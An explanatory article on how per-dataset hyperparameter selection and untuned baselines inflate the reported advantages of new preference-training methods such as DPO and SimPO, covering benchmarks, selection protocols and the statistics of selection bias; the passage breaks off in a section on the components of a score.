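# Choosing the best hyperparameters for each dataset in preference-learning papers, and how this distorts comparisons with baselines

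## How preference-training methods are compared, and where the choice of settings enters

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Researchers have proposed many methods for this stage since 2023, and a paper that introduces a new method usually supports it with a table showing that it scores higher than existing methods, called baselines. Each method's scores depend on its hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training.

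If researchers tune the hyperparameters of their own preference-training method for each dataset but run the baselines with values copied from earlier work, some of the reported difference in scores comes from the tuning rather than the method.

### Answer pairs, the SFT model and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Before preference training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises this probability for a collection of example answers. The resulting SFT model follows instructions, but it has not been trained on which of two passable answers people prefer.

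Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the basic method described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and people mark the better one. Much of the later research doesn't use human judges. In two of the four training setups in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), the SFT model wrote five answers per prompt, a separate ranking model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

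Preference training starts from the SFT model and changes its weights. Many methods also keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, to measure how far the trained model has moved. This distance matters because the preference data contain little information about answers unlike those the SFT model would write, so a model that moves too far can satisfy the training criterion and still produce bad text.

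### The DPO loss

Before 2023, developers usually trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-reward answers, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The penalty was a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses an algebraic shortcut to avoid training a separate reward model.

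Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that best trades reward against that penalty is

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z$, which depends only on the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The term with $Z$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains contains only the two language models, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss for one pair:

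$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the values of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred and rejected answers. They measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable each answer has become since training began. The loss falls as $g_w$ increases relative to $g_l$, and training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

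At the start of training the two models are identical, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are zero and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The size of each pair's gradient depends on the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta = g_w - g_l$. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the two answers. It falls to about 0.12 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2, which requires a $\Delta$ of 20 when beta is 0.1 and 200 when beta is 0.01. With a small beta, the pairs therefore keep changing the weights for longer and the model ends up further from the reference. This is consistent with beta's original role, which was to set the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

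The learning rate controls the size of the optimiser's step at each weight update, whatever the loss. Too small a learning rate leaves the SFT model almost unchanged after one pass through the data, and too large a one can make the output repetitive or incoherent. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, describe beta as setting the trade-off between fitting the preference pairs and staying near the reference model, and recommend searching beta and the learning rate jointly.

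Rafailov and colleagues' default settings for DPO were a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and batches of 64 pairs. For summarising Reddit posts they raised beta to 0.5, but they note that they "did not meaningfully tune" it, so the results may understate what DPO can do. These defaults were a reasonable first guess for the models of the time, which had at most six billion parameters in their experiments, but the derivation of DPO does not show that a beta of 0.1 is right for other models or datasets.

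### The SimPO loss

SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. Its developers' complaint was that DPO trains one quantity while text generation depends on another. DPO rewards an answer for having gained probability relative to the reference, whereas a model choosing its words uses only its own probabilities. After DPO training, Meng and colleagues found, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They therefore built the loss directly on that average:

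$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

The symbols $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. Dividing by them stops long answers from counting as improbable merely because they have more token probabilities to multiply. Gamma ($\gamma$) is the target margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Meng and colleagues ended up using several combinations of settings, including a beta of 2.0 with a gamma of 1.6. With those values, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero when the preferred answer's average log probability is 0.8 higher than the rejected answer's. The geometric average of its token probabilities is then about 2.2 times as high. In their tests, raising gamma first improved the win rate and then lowered it.

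Beta is still a multiplier in SimPO, but it no longer relates to distance from a reference model, because SimPO doesn't use one. DPO adds up log probabilities over an entire answer and typically uses a beta of 0.1 or less. SimPO averages them, which gives much smaller numbers, so it needs a beta of 2 or more. The two methods therefore can't usefully share a setting, meaning a complete set of values for the hyperparameters that researchers vary. Researchers have to choose a setting for each method separately and decide how thoroughly to search for it.

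### Benchmarks and judge models

A request like "help me write a letter to my landlord" has no single correct answer, so preference-training papers mostly use a strong language model as the judge. In the two benchmarks most common in these papers, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the trained model answers a fixed list of prompts. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, and the score is the trained model's win rate.

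AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Raw win rates favored long answers. When Dubois and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%; when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they introduced the length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and how hard the prompt is. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate from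 the other two. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate under the same instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control does not fully remove the effect of answer length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single trained model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length requested. This six-point difference is about as large as the biggest advantage of SimPO over DPO that Meng and colleagues measured on this benchmark.

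Arena-Hard is a smaller and harder benchmark. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how its 500 prompts, most of them technical problems, were filtered from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena. Each model's answers are compared with those of an early GPT-4 (version 0314). The judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, first generates its own solution and then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues turn these into a win rate and resample them to get a confidence interval. The original benchmark doesn't correct for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours longer answers.

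Papers from 2024 often add MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. It separates models poorly. Li and colleagues found non-overlapping confidence intervals for 22.6% of model pairs on MT-Bench, compared with 87.4% on Arena-Hard.

OpenAI shut off gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged both benchmarks in the SimPO experiments, on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post in its developer forum. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make to its users, lists the same date for the model that Arena-Hard compares others against. Anyone who suspects that a baseline in a 2024 table would have done better at another setting can still train that model, but has to rescore the whole table with a different judge to compare the results. Newer work uses other judges. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 500 new hard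 prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts and needs GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as its judge, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the benchmark's code repository. Mahadik and colleagues still score with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but use two judges with downloadable weights.

### How a results table arises

The main table in the SimPO paper is typical of the genre. Its rows are the SFT model and nine training methods. Its columns cover four data conditions, a data condition being one dataset, base model or level of label noise for which the researchers report a separate result. Here the four conditions are two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a "Base" version that the researchers fine-tuned themselves and an "Instruct" version that they took ready-made. Four of the ten rows, with length-controlled win rates in percent, look like this:

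| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

To fill one cell in a method's row, the researchers pick a setting, train the SFT model with it, have the trained model answer the 805 prompts, and send the answers to the judge. If they try twelve settings, they do this up to twelve times, but only one score goes into the table. The setting behind that score and the other eleven scores appear in an appendix or are not reported.

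Some settings are also chosen after training, such as the temperature, a number that controls how random the word choice is when a model generates text. Meng and colleagues used 0.7 for one condition, 0.5 for another and 0.9 for the two Llama conditions, with the same value for all methods within a condition. They chose the value for Llama-3-Base by trying five temperatures with DPO, so any advantage from this search went to DPO, a baseline.

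### Four protocols

Papers differ in which settings they allow into the table. Four protocols cover most of the practice:

- Protocol A: the new method appears at its best setting for each data condition, and the baseline appears at its default setting.
- Protocol B: both methods appear at their best setting for each data condition.
- Protocol C: each method has one setting, which the researchers use for all data conditions.
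- Protocol D: the researchers choose the settings on separate data, then score each method once on held-out prompts, test questions that played no part in the choice.

Per-dataset selection means reporting the best setting for each condition. Protocol A does this for one method, and protocol B does it for both. Protocol C uses single-setting selection.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to compare a new method's best variant, found by a grid search, with a baseline at fixed default values. This has an innocent explanation, since a new method has no defaults yet and its inventors must search for workable settings, while the baseline already has defaults and retraining it a dozen times costs money. But this comparison, protocol A, does not match the choice users face. They would tune whichever method they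 picked if they could afford to, and otherwise run it at its default settings.

Protocol B takes more work. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, where they tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for every method in each of three scenarios. The protocol treats the methods alike if each gets a comparable search. All the scores in the table can still be too high, because each is the best of many scores measured on the same prompts.

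Under protocol C, researchers may use the default setting for every method, or they may use the setting with the best average score over the conditions. The second option still selects the highest score, but gives researchers fewer opportunities to choose. Under protocol D, researchers may pick a setting for each condition or one for all of them, as long as the final score comes from prompts that did not influence the choice.

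### An invented example with two identical methods

The following numbers are invented. A "new" method and a baseline are the same method under two names, so their scores are identical at every setting. They are compared on three datasets. The only hyperparameter is beta, which has three candidate values and a default of 0.1.

| Dataset | beta = 0.01 | beta = 0.05 | beta = 0.1 (default) | Best per dataset |
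|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| Y | 22 | 27 | 24 | 27 |
| Z | 20 | 23 | 26 | 26 |
| Average | 24.00 | 25.33 | 24.67 | 27.67 |

Under protocol A, the published table would show scores of 30, 27 and 26 for the new method and 24, 24 and 26 for the baseline on X, Y and Z. The new method would appear to lead by six points on X and three on Y and to tie on Z, an average lead of 3.0 points, even though the two methods are identical. If the default is among the values tried, the new method cannot lose on any dataset, because the best value scores at least as high as the default.

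The 3.0 points have two parts. Moving from the default to the best single setting, 0.05, raises the average from 24.67 to 25.33, a gain of 0.67. Choosing a different beta for each dataset raises it again from 25.33 to 27.67, which adds 2.33. In general, with $s(d,h)$ for the score on dataset $d$ at setting $h$, $h_0$ for the default and a bar for the average over datasets,

$$\overline{\max_h s(d,h)} - \overline{s(d,h_0)} = \Big[\max_h \overline{s(d,h)} - \overline{s(d,h_0)}\Big] + \Big[\overline{\max_h s(d,h)} - \max_h \overline{s(d,h)}\Big].$$

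The first bracket is the gain from moving away from the default setting, and the second is the gain from choosing a setting for each dataset. Neither can be negative, and the second is zero only if one setting is best, or tied for best, on every dataset.

Protocols B and C give the correct difference of zero here, with 27.67 against 27.67 under B and 25.33 against 25.33 under C. Protocol D also gives zero, because the same search on the same separate data selects the same settings for both names.

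When the methods differ, protocol A adds the tuning gain the baseline missed to the difference protocol B would show. If the new method scores one point lower than the baseline at every beta on every dataset, its best scores average 26.67. Under protocol A it still appears 2.0 points better than the baseline, which averages 24.67, although it is one point worse under protocols B and C.

It is unclear from the example whether a user would benefit from the 2.33 points. Training on dataset X may really work better with a small beta, in which case anyone training on X should use 0.01 with either method. Or the score of 30 may be partly due to the particular prompts and the judge's inconsistency, in which case it will drop on new prompts. The table can't distinguish these cases, but scoring the same trained models on new prompts would help. If the model trained on X at 0.01 scores near 30 again,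 the advantage of a small beta is probably real, but if it drops to 26, the extra four points were mostly luck.

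## Why the best of several noisy scores overstates a method

Suppose a researcher trains a model with DPO at twelve values of beta that all work equally well, then scores the twelve models on AlpacaEval 2. The scores will still differ, because the prompts happen to suit some models better than others, the judge is not perfectly consistent, and training is partly random. The method's true score is the average over endless repetitions with new training runs, new prompts of the same kind and new judgments. If the researcher reports only the highest of the twelve scores, it will on average exceed the true score, and this average excess is the selection bias.

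The size of the overstatement depends on how many settings the researcher tried, how noisy each score is, and how much of that noise the settings share. It also depends on whether the researcher chose one setting for all datasets or a separate one for each.

### The expected maximum of k scores

Suppose all $k$ settings have the same true score $\mu$. The observed score of setting $i$ is $x_i = \mu + s z_i$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal draws and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score.

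The highest of the $k$ draws lies below a value $t$ only if all of them do. This has probability $\Phi(t)^k$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a single draw lies below $t$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over that density gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i x_i\big] = \mu + c_k\, s, \qquad c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} t \; k\, \varphi(t)\, \Phi(t)^{k-1}\, dt,$$

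with $\varphi$ the normal density. The case of two settings is easy to check by hand. The higher of two scores lies above their midpoint by half the gap between them, and the average gap between two standard normal draws is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13, so $c_2$ is 0.56.

| Settings tried ($k$) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_k$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.23 |
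| $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.78 |

Most of these values of $c_k$ follow from a table in Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. For other values of $k$, the statistician Gunnar Blom's approximation is $c_k \approx \Phi^{-1}\big((k-0.375)/(k+0.25)\big)$, which is within 0.01 of the exact value at $k=12$ and $k=48$. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) uses Blom's work to estimate how large a lead the best of many equally good statistical models would show by chance.

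The last row of the table is an upper bound on $c_k$. For any positive $t$, Jensen's inequality and the fact that a maximum of positive numbers is no larger than their sum give

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t \max_i z_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t z_i}\big] = k\, e^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \le (\ln k)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln k}$, so the bias is at most $s\sqrt{2 \ln k}$. The proof doesn't use independence, so the bound holds even when the scores are correlated. The bound is loose for searches of ordinary size, and with twelve settings it exceeds the exact value by 37%.

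The bias grows quickly at first and then slowly with the number of settings tried. Going from 3 settings to 12 nearly doubles it, while going from 12 to 48 adds only another 37%. Trying just three values of beta therefore produces about half the bias of trying twelve.

The bias exists even if the noise is not normal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected maximum of two or more independent scores from the same distribution is higher than the expected single score whenever the scores vary at all. The settings in a real search are also not equally good, which makes $c_k s$ an upper limit on the bias, because a setting several standard deviations worse than the best one rarely gets the top score and so adds almost nothing to the bias.

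### Noise that the settings share

The calculation so far assumes the scores are independent, but researchers normally test all settings on the same prompts. If those prompts are hard for this kind of model, all the scores drop together and the ranking stays the same. This shared noise makes every score in the table unreliable, but it doesn't favor any setting.

To separate the shared part, write the noise in each score as

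$$z_i = \sqrt{r}\; u + \sqrt{1-r}\; v_i,$$

where $u$ is common to all settings, the $v_i$ are independent of it and of each other, and all are standard normal. Any two scores then have correlation $r$. The maximum over $i$ is $\sqrt{r}\,u$ plus $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the maximum of the $v_i$. Since $u$ averages zero, the bias is

$$c_k\, s\, \sqrt{1-r}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 lowers the bias by 29%, a correlation of 0.75 by 50%, and a correlation of 0.9 by about 68%. Researchers can estimate $s\sqrt{1-r}$ without knowing $s$ or $r$ separately, by dividing the standard deviation of the difference between two equally good settings' scores by $\sqrt{2}$.

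Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect with one seven-billion-parameter language model in eight configurations, which varied in temperature, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. They first tested every configuration on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and treated the result as its "true" accuracy. Then they repeatedly drew small samples of questions and picked the highest-scoring configuration. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When the 64 questions were split into separate sets of eight, one for each configuration, the excess was 18.87 points. Using eight questions per configuration instead of 64 multiplies the standard deviation of each score by 2.8, which explains a good part of the sixfold increase. Much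 of the rest arises because the configurations no longer share the noise that comes from answering the same questions.

In the same experiment, real differences between configurations reduced the overstatement. With shared questions, the largest of the eight noise terms averaged 5.15 points, but the reported excess was only 3.09, because the configuration with the largest noise term was often not good enough to get the highest score.

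### Choosing for each dataset or once for all

When the researcher compares methods on $D$ datasets with the same $k$ settings on each, per-dataset selection takes the highest score on each dataset and averages these scores. Each score is too high by $c_k s$ on average, and so is their mean, however many datasets there are. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors because they are nearly always positive.

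Single-setting selection reverses the order of the two steps. The researcher first averages each setting's scores over the datasets, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $s/\sqrt{D}$, and only then takes the maximum. The bias becomes

$$\frac{c_k\, s}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that the expected maximum of several parallel sums grows with the square root of the number of terms. Dividing by the number of terms gives the formula above.

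With twelve settings and a noise of one point per score, the numbers are:

| Datasets | Bias, one choice per dataset | Bias, one choice for all | Standard error of an average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The last column is the error bar a reader would calculate from the one-point noise. Per-dataset selection puts the average 3.3 error bars above the true value with four datasets, and 6.5 above it with sixteen. Adding datasets normally makes a comparison more trustworthy, but here it makes a nonexistent gain look more certain. People usually defend a small improvement by saying that it appears on every dataset, but this defence is weak when the authors chose a setting for each dataset.

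Counting the options gives another way to see why the bias doesn't shrink. Choosing one of twelve settings separately on four datasets amounts to choosing the best of $12^4 = 20{,}736$ combinations, although the researcher trained only 48 models. The average score of each combination has noise $s/\sqrt{D}$, but there are $k^D$ of them, so the bound from earlier becomes

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{D}} \sqrt{2 \ln k^D} = s \sqrt{2 \ln k}.$$

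The growth in the number of combinations cancels the benefit of averaging exactly.

The comparison of 1.63 with 0.81 assumes that all twelve settings are equally good on all four datasets, and that the noise is normal, equally large everywhere, and independent between settings and between datasets. Shared prompts within a dataset would lower both figures by the same factor $\sqrt{1-r}$. If two of the "datasets" are benchmarks for the same trained models, one lucky training run raises both scores, and choosing one setting for all datasets loses part of its advantage. If the best beta differs between datasets, part of the gain from choosing per dataset is real.

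The baseline's tuning determines how much of this bias ends up in the reported lead. A baseline run at one fixed default setting has no selection bias, so the lead includes all of the new method's bias. If both methods get the same search and have equally noisy scores, the two biases cancel on average. If the new method is searched over twelve settings and the baseline over three, the biases differ by $(1.63 - 0.85)\,s$, or 0.78 points when $s$ is one point.

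### Prompts, judge and training seed

In practice, $s$ combines several kinds of noise, which differ in how much the hyperparameter settings share them and in what a researcher can do about them.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. The first comes from the choice of questions and would remain even if the model's average result on every question were known exactly. The second comes from the randomness of the model's answers to a given question. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the first part, since similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, but it doesn't reduce the second, because each model's answers are sampled separately.

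For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two typical models at 6 points if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems, and at 4 points if it accounts for this. Also averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to 1 or 2 points. On most of the benchmarks in the study, the randomness of the answers added more noise to such differences than the choice of questions did. In preference training, researchers usually sample one answer per prompt at a temperature well above zero, so most of the noise may not be shared between hyperparameter settings, and this unshared noise can inflate the best score.

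The judge adds two kinds of noise. The first is random, as the same judge sometimes reverses its verdict when given the same pair of answers again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that setting the judge's temperature to zero reduces these reversals by 43 to 79%. Random errors largely average out over hundreds of prompts, but the second kind, consistent bias that differs between judges, does not. In the same study, about one outcome in four depended on which judge model the researchers used. A setting that happens to benefit from one judge's bias will keep its advantage on new prompts with that judge but may lose it with another.

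The third source of noise is the training seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In preference training, it typically determines the order of the training pairs, among other things. Two runs with identical hyperparameters but different seeds produce different models, and one may be better. Adding test prompts measures that difference more precisely but doesn't remove it. Scoring the winning model again on new prompts doesn't reveal that its seed was lucky, because the model really is better than a typical one. Only retraining with the same hyperparameters and other seeds shows what the method usually achieves.

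Seed noise also can't be inferred from the other kinds of noise. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed and found significant differences more often than chance would produce on one question-answering benchmark, but less often on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

### From wrong choices to wrong rankings

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, made the standard argument that this bias can mislead comparisons in machine learning. They used kernel classifiers, which were popular before deep learning, on thirteen small datasets.

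Their first finding is that noise in the selection can lead researchers to a worse setting, as well as inflate the reported score. They compared a simple version of a classifier, with two hyperparameters, with a flexible version that had an additional hyperparameter for nearly every input variable. The flexible version contains the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse, but it did significantly worse on most of the datasets. On a heart disease dataset with thirteen input variables, the flexible version scored better on the criterion used for tuning but had a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one, because the search had fitted the hyperparameters to chance features of the sample.

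They also examined a protocol used in published comparisons, in which researchers tuned the hyperparameters once on all the data and then measured the error by repeatedly splitting the same data into training and test parts. This understated the error on all thirteen datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. In many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing methods.

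Another experiment resembles protocol A, in which only the new method gets its best settings. Under a sound protocol, three classifiers were practically tied, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 over the thirteen datasets. Cawley and Talbot then evaluated one of them, unchanged, with a second biased protocol that had been common for these datasets, and kept the sound protocol for the other two. The favoured classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, the other two both worsened to 2.38, and the difference became statistically significant.

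When they used the biased protocol for all three, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear, with ranks of 1.54, 2.23 and 2.23. On five of the thirteen datasets, the bias helped the first classifier significantly more than it helped one of its rivals. They also found that the bias grew with the noise in a method's own tuning procedure, so the comparison was unfair even when every method used the same protocol, because the method with the least reliable tuning gained the most.

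### Tuning one side or every side on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, studied this question in modern neural networks and reached a milder conclusion. They ran each of eight network designs 30 times on each of five benchmarks and tried 30 random hyperparameter settings per run, for a total of 36,000 trained models. Each run used a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets. In each run, they picked the model with the highest validation score and the model with the highest test score. The difference between the two models' test scores is the inflation caused by tuning on the test set, and it can't be negative because the second model was chosen for having the highest test score.

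They then ranked the eight designs under two conditions. In the first, they tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on validation data. In the second, they tuned all eight on the test set. The table shows the inflation, averaged over the eight designs, and the number of designs that overtook a rival.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Overtakes, one side tuned on test set | Overtakes, all sides tuned on test set |
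|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (synthetic signals) | 736 | 1.13 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 11,040 | 0.12 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.80 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 750 | 1.28 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.62 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Of the 40 designs, 18 overtook a rival when only that design was tuned on the test set, and 2 did when all designs were. The inflation was largest on the smallest test set and almost zero on the largest, as expected if noise causes it. A check on CIFAR-10 also supports this explanation. On 2,000 new photographs, the models picked on the test set averaged 86.12% and those picked on the validation set 86.16%, so the small gain from test-set tuning had disappeared.

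Fregonara and colleagues argue that test-set tuning is fairly benign when everyone does it, because it raised all scores by a similar amount and never changed which design came first. Both changes of rank in the second condition were between neighbouring designs, 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, far less than the variation from run to run. The inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of 40 cases. They don't recommend the practice, and they call a comparison between a test-tuned and a validation-tuned model unfair. They worry that honest newcomers have no way to compare their results with published ones that others tuned on the test set.

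The argument holds when the methods' scores are about equally noisy and their searches are equally large. All eight designs on a benchmark had the same hyperparameter ranges and the same 30 attempts, so their similar inflation isn't surprising. Cawley and Talbot found unequal bias because their methods had tuning procedures that were not equally reliable. Preference-training methods may be closer to this second case. SimPO has a target margin to tune that DPO lacks, and a search has more variation to exploit when a method occasionally fails at some settings.

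The figure of 18 overtakes also leaves out part of the effect of protocol A. The disadvantaged designs in that experiment were still tuned on validation data, over 30 settings. A preference-training baseline at its default setting has not been tuned on the dataset, so it may score worse by comparison because of both the selection bias and the lack of tuning.

### Test-set selection and unequal compute

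*Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates these two disadvantages. It audits Orcetra, a program Zhang and Zhao built to search automatically for a good model for a table of data. On 513 public datasets, with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1%. The established programs AutoGluon and FLAML won 21.6% and 10.9%, and the rest were ties. In the direct comparison between Orcetra and FLAML, a standard significance test gave a p-value of about $10^{-45}$.

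The comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while its competitors chose their models using the training data. It also checked the time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds per dataset, twice the limit and about twice AutoGluon's time. The tiny p-value does not rule out these faults as the cause of Orcetra's wins, because the significance test only tested whether Orcetra won more often than it lost, and both faults favored it on dataset after dataset.

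Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets with separate validation data, an enforced time limit and equal computing power. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over each competitor was no longer significant. To isolate the effect of the selection rule, they recorded the result each rule would have given for the same searches. On the 104 datasets in this analysis, choosing on validation data instead of test data reduced the share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7%. They attribute most of the rest of the original drop to unequal computing power.

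The bias in accuracy was small too. Among the first 80 candidates of a search, the best test score was on average 0.27 points higher than the test score of the candidate chosen on validation data. Among the first two, the difference was 0.11 points. Before the rerun they had calculated an upper bound of 1.30 points from $s\sqrt{2 \ln k}$, where $s$ is the standard error of a single model's accuracy and $k$ is 40. They attribute the gap between 0.27 and 1.30 mainly to shared noise, since all candidates were scored on the same test rows. Shared noise could explain the whole gap only if the correlation between candidates' scores were above 0.9. But the two figures also measure slightly different things, since the bound compares the best score with that of an average candidate, while the 0.27 points compare it with that of a candidate already selected for doing well on validation data.

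A bias of 0.27 points could still determine the winner on 4.8% of the datasets because the scores were so close. In the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead over its better competitor on classification tasks was 0.10 points. Win counts are therefore more sensitive to selection bias than average scores are.

### The size of the bias in preference training

Neither study shows how large the bias is in preference training. Both used tasks with a known correct answer for every test example, so they needed no judge and usually didn't involve sampling long texts. Judging and sampling add noise that the settings don't share, which could make the bias larger in preference training. But many preference-training searches cover fewer than the 30 settings in the first study or the 80 candidates in the second, which would make it smaller. Orcetra's median classification test set was also larger,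 with 6,000 rows, more than seven times the number of prompts in AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard.

Mahadik and colleagues ran a large grid of DPO configurations but trained each with only one seed, and they note that the variation between seeds remains unmeasured. Viakhirev and colleagues did not retrain their model.

The bias can still be estimated roughly. A raw win rate of 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 805}$, or 1.4 points, which includes noise from the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers and the judge's random errors. The best score among twelve equally good settings would then have an upward bias of at most 2.3 points if the settings shared none of this noise, 1.6 points if their noise had a correlation of 0.5, and 1.0 point if the correlation were 0.8. Seed noise with a standard deviation of one point would raise the bound at a correlation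 of 0.5 from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

In the table by Meng and colleagues, SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. A bias of one or two points would account for a substantial part of such a lead, but not all of it. How much this bias inflates those leads, if at all, depends on how thoroughly Meng and colleagues also tuned DPO.

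## Real gains from tuning, and what a baseline at default settings loses

Selection noise explains only part of the gap between a tuned method and a baseline at its default setting. Changing beta or the learning rate also changes the trained model's actual quality, sometimes by more than preference training adds to the SFT model. A baseline left at its default misses the improvement from tuning.

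### Four parts of a score

Let $x(d,h)$ be the score of one method on data condition $d$ at setting $h$. It is the sum of four parts:

$$x(d,h) = m(d) + a(h) + f(d,h) + e(d,h).$$

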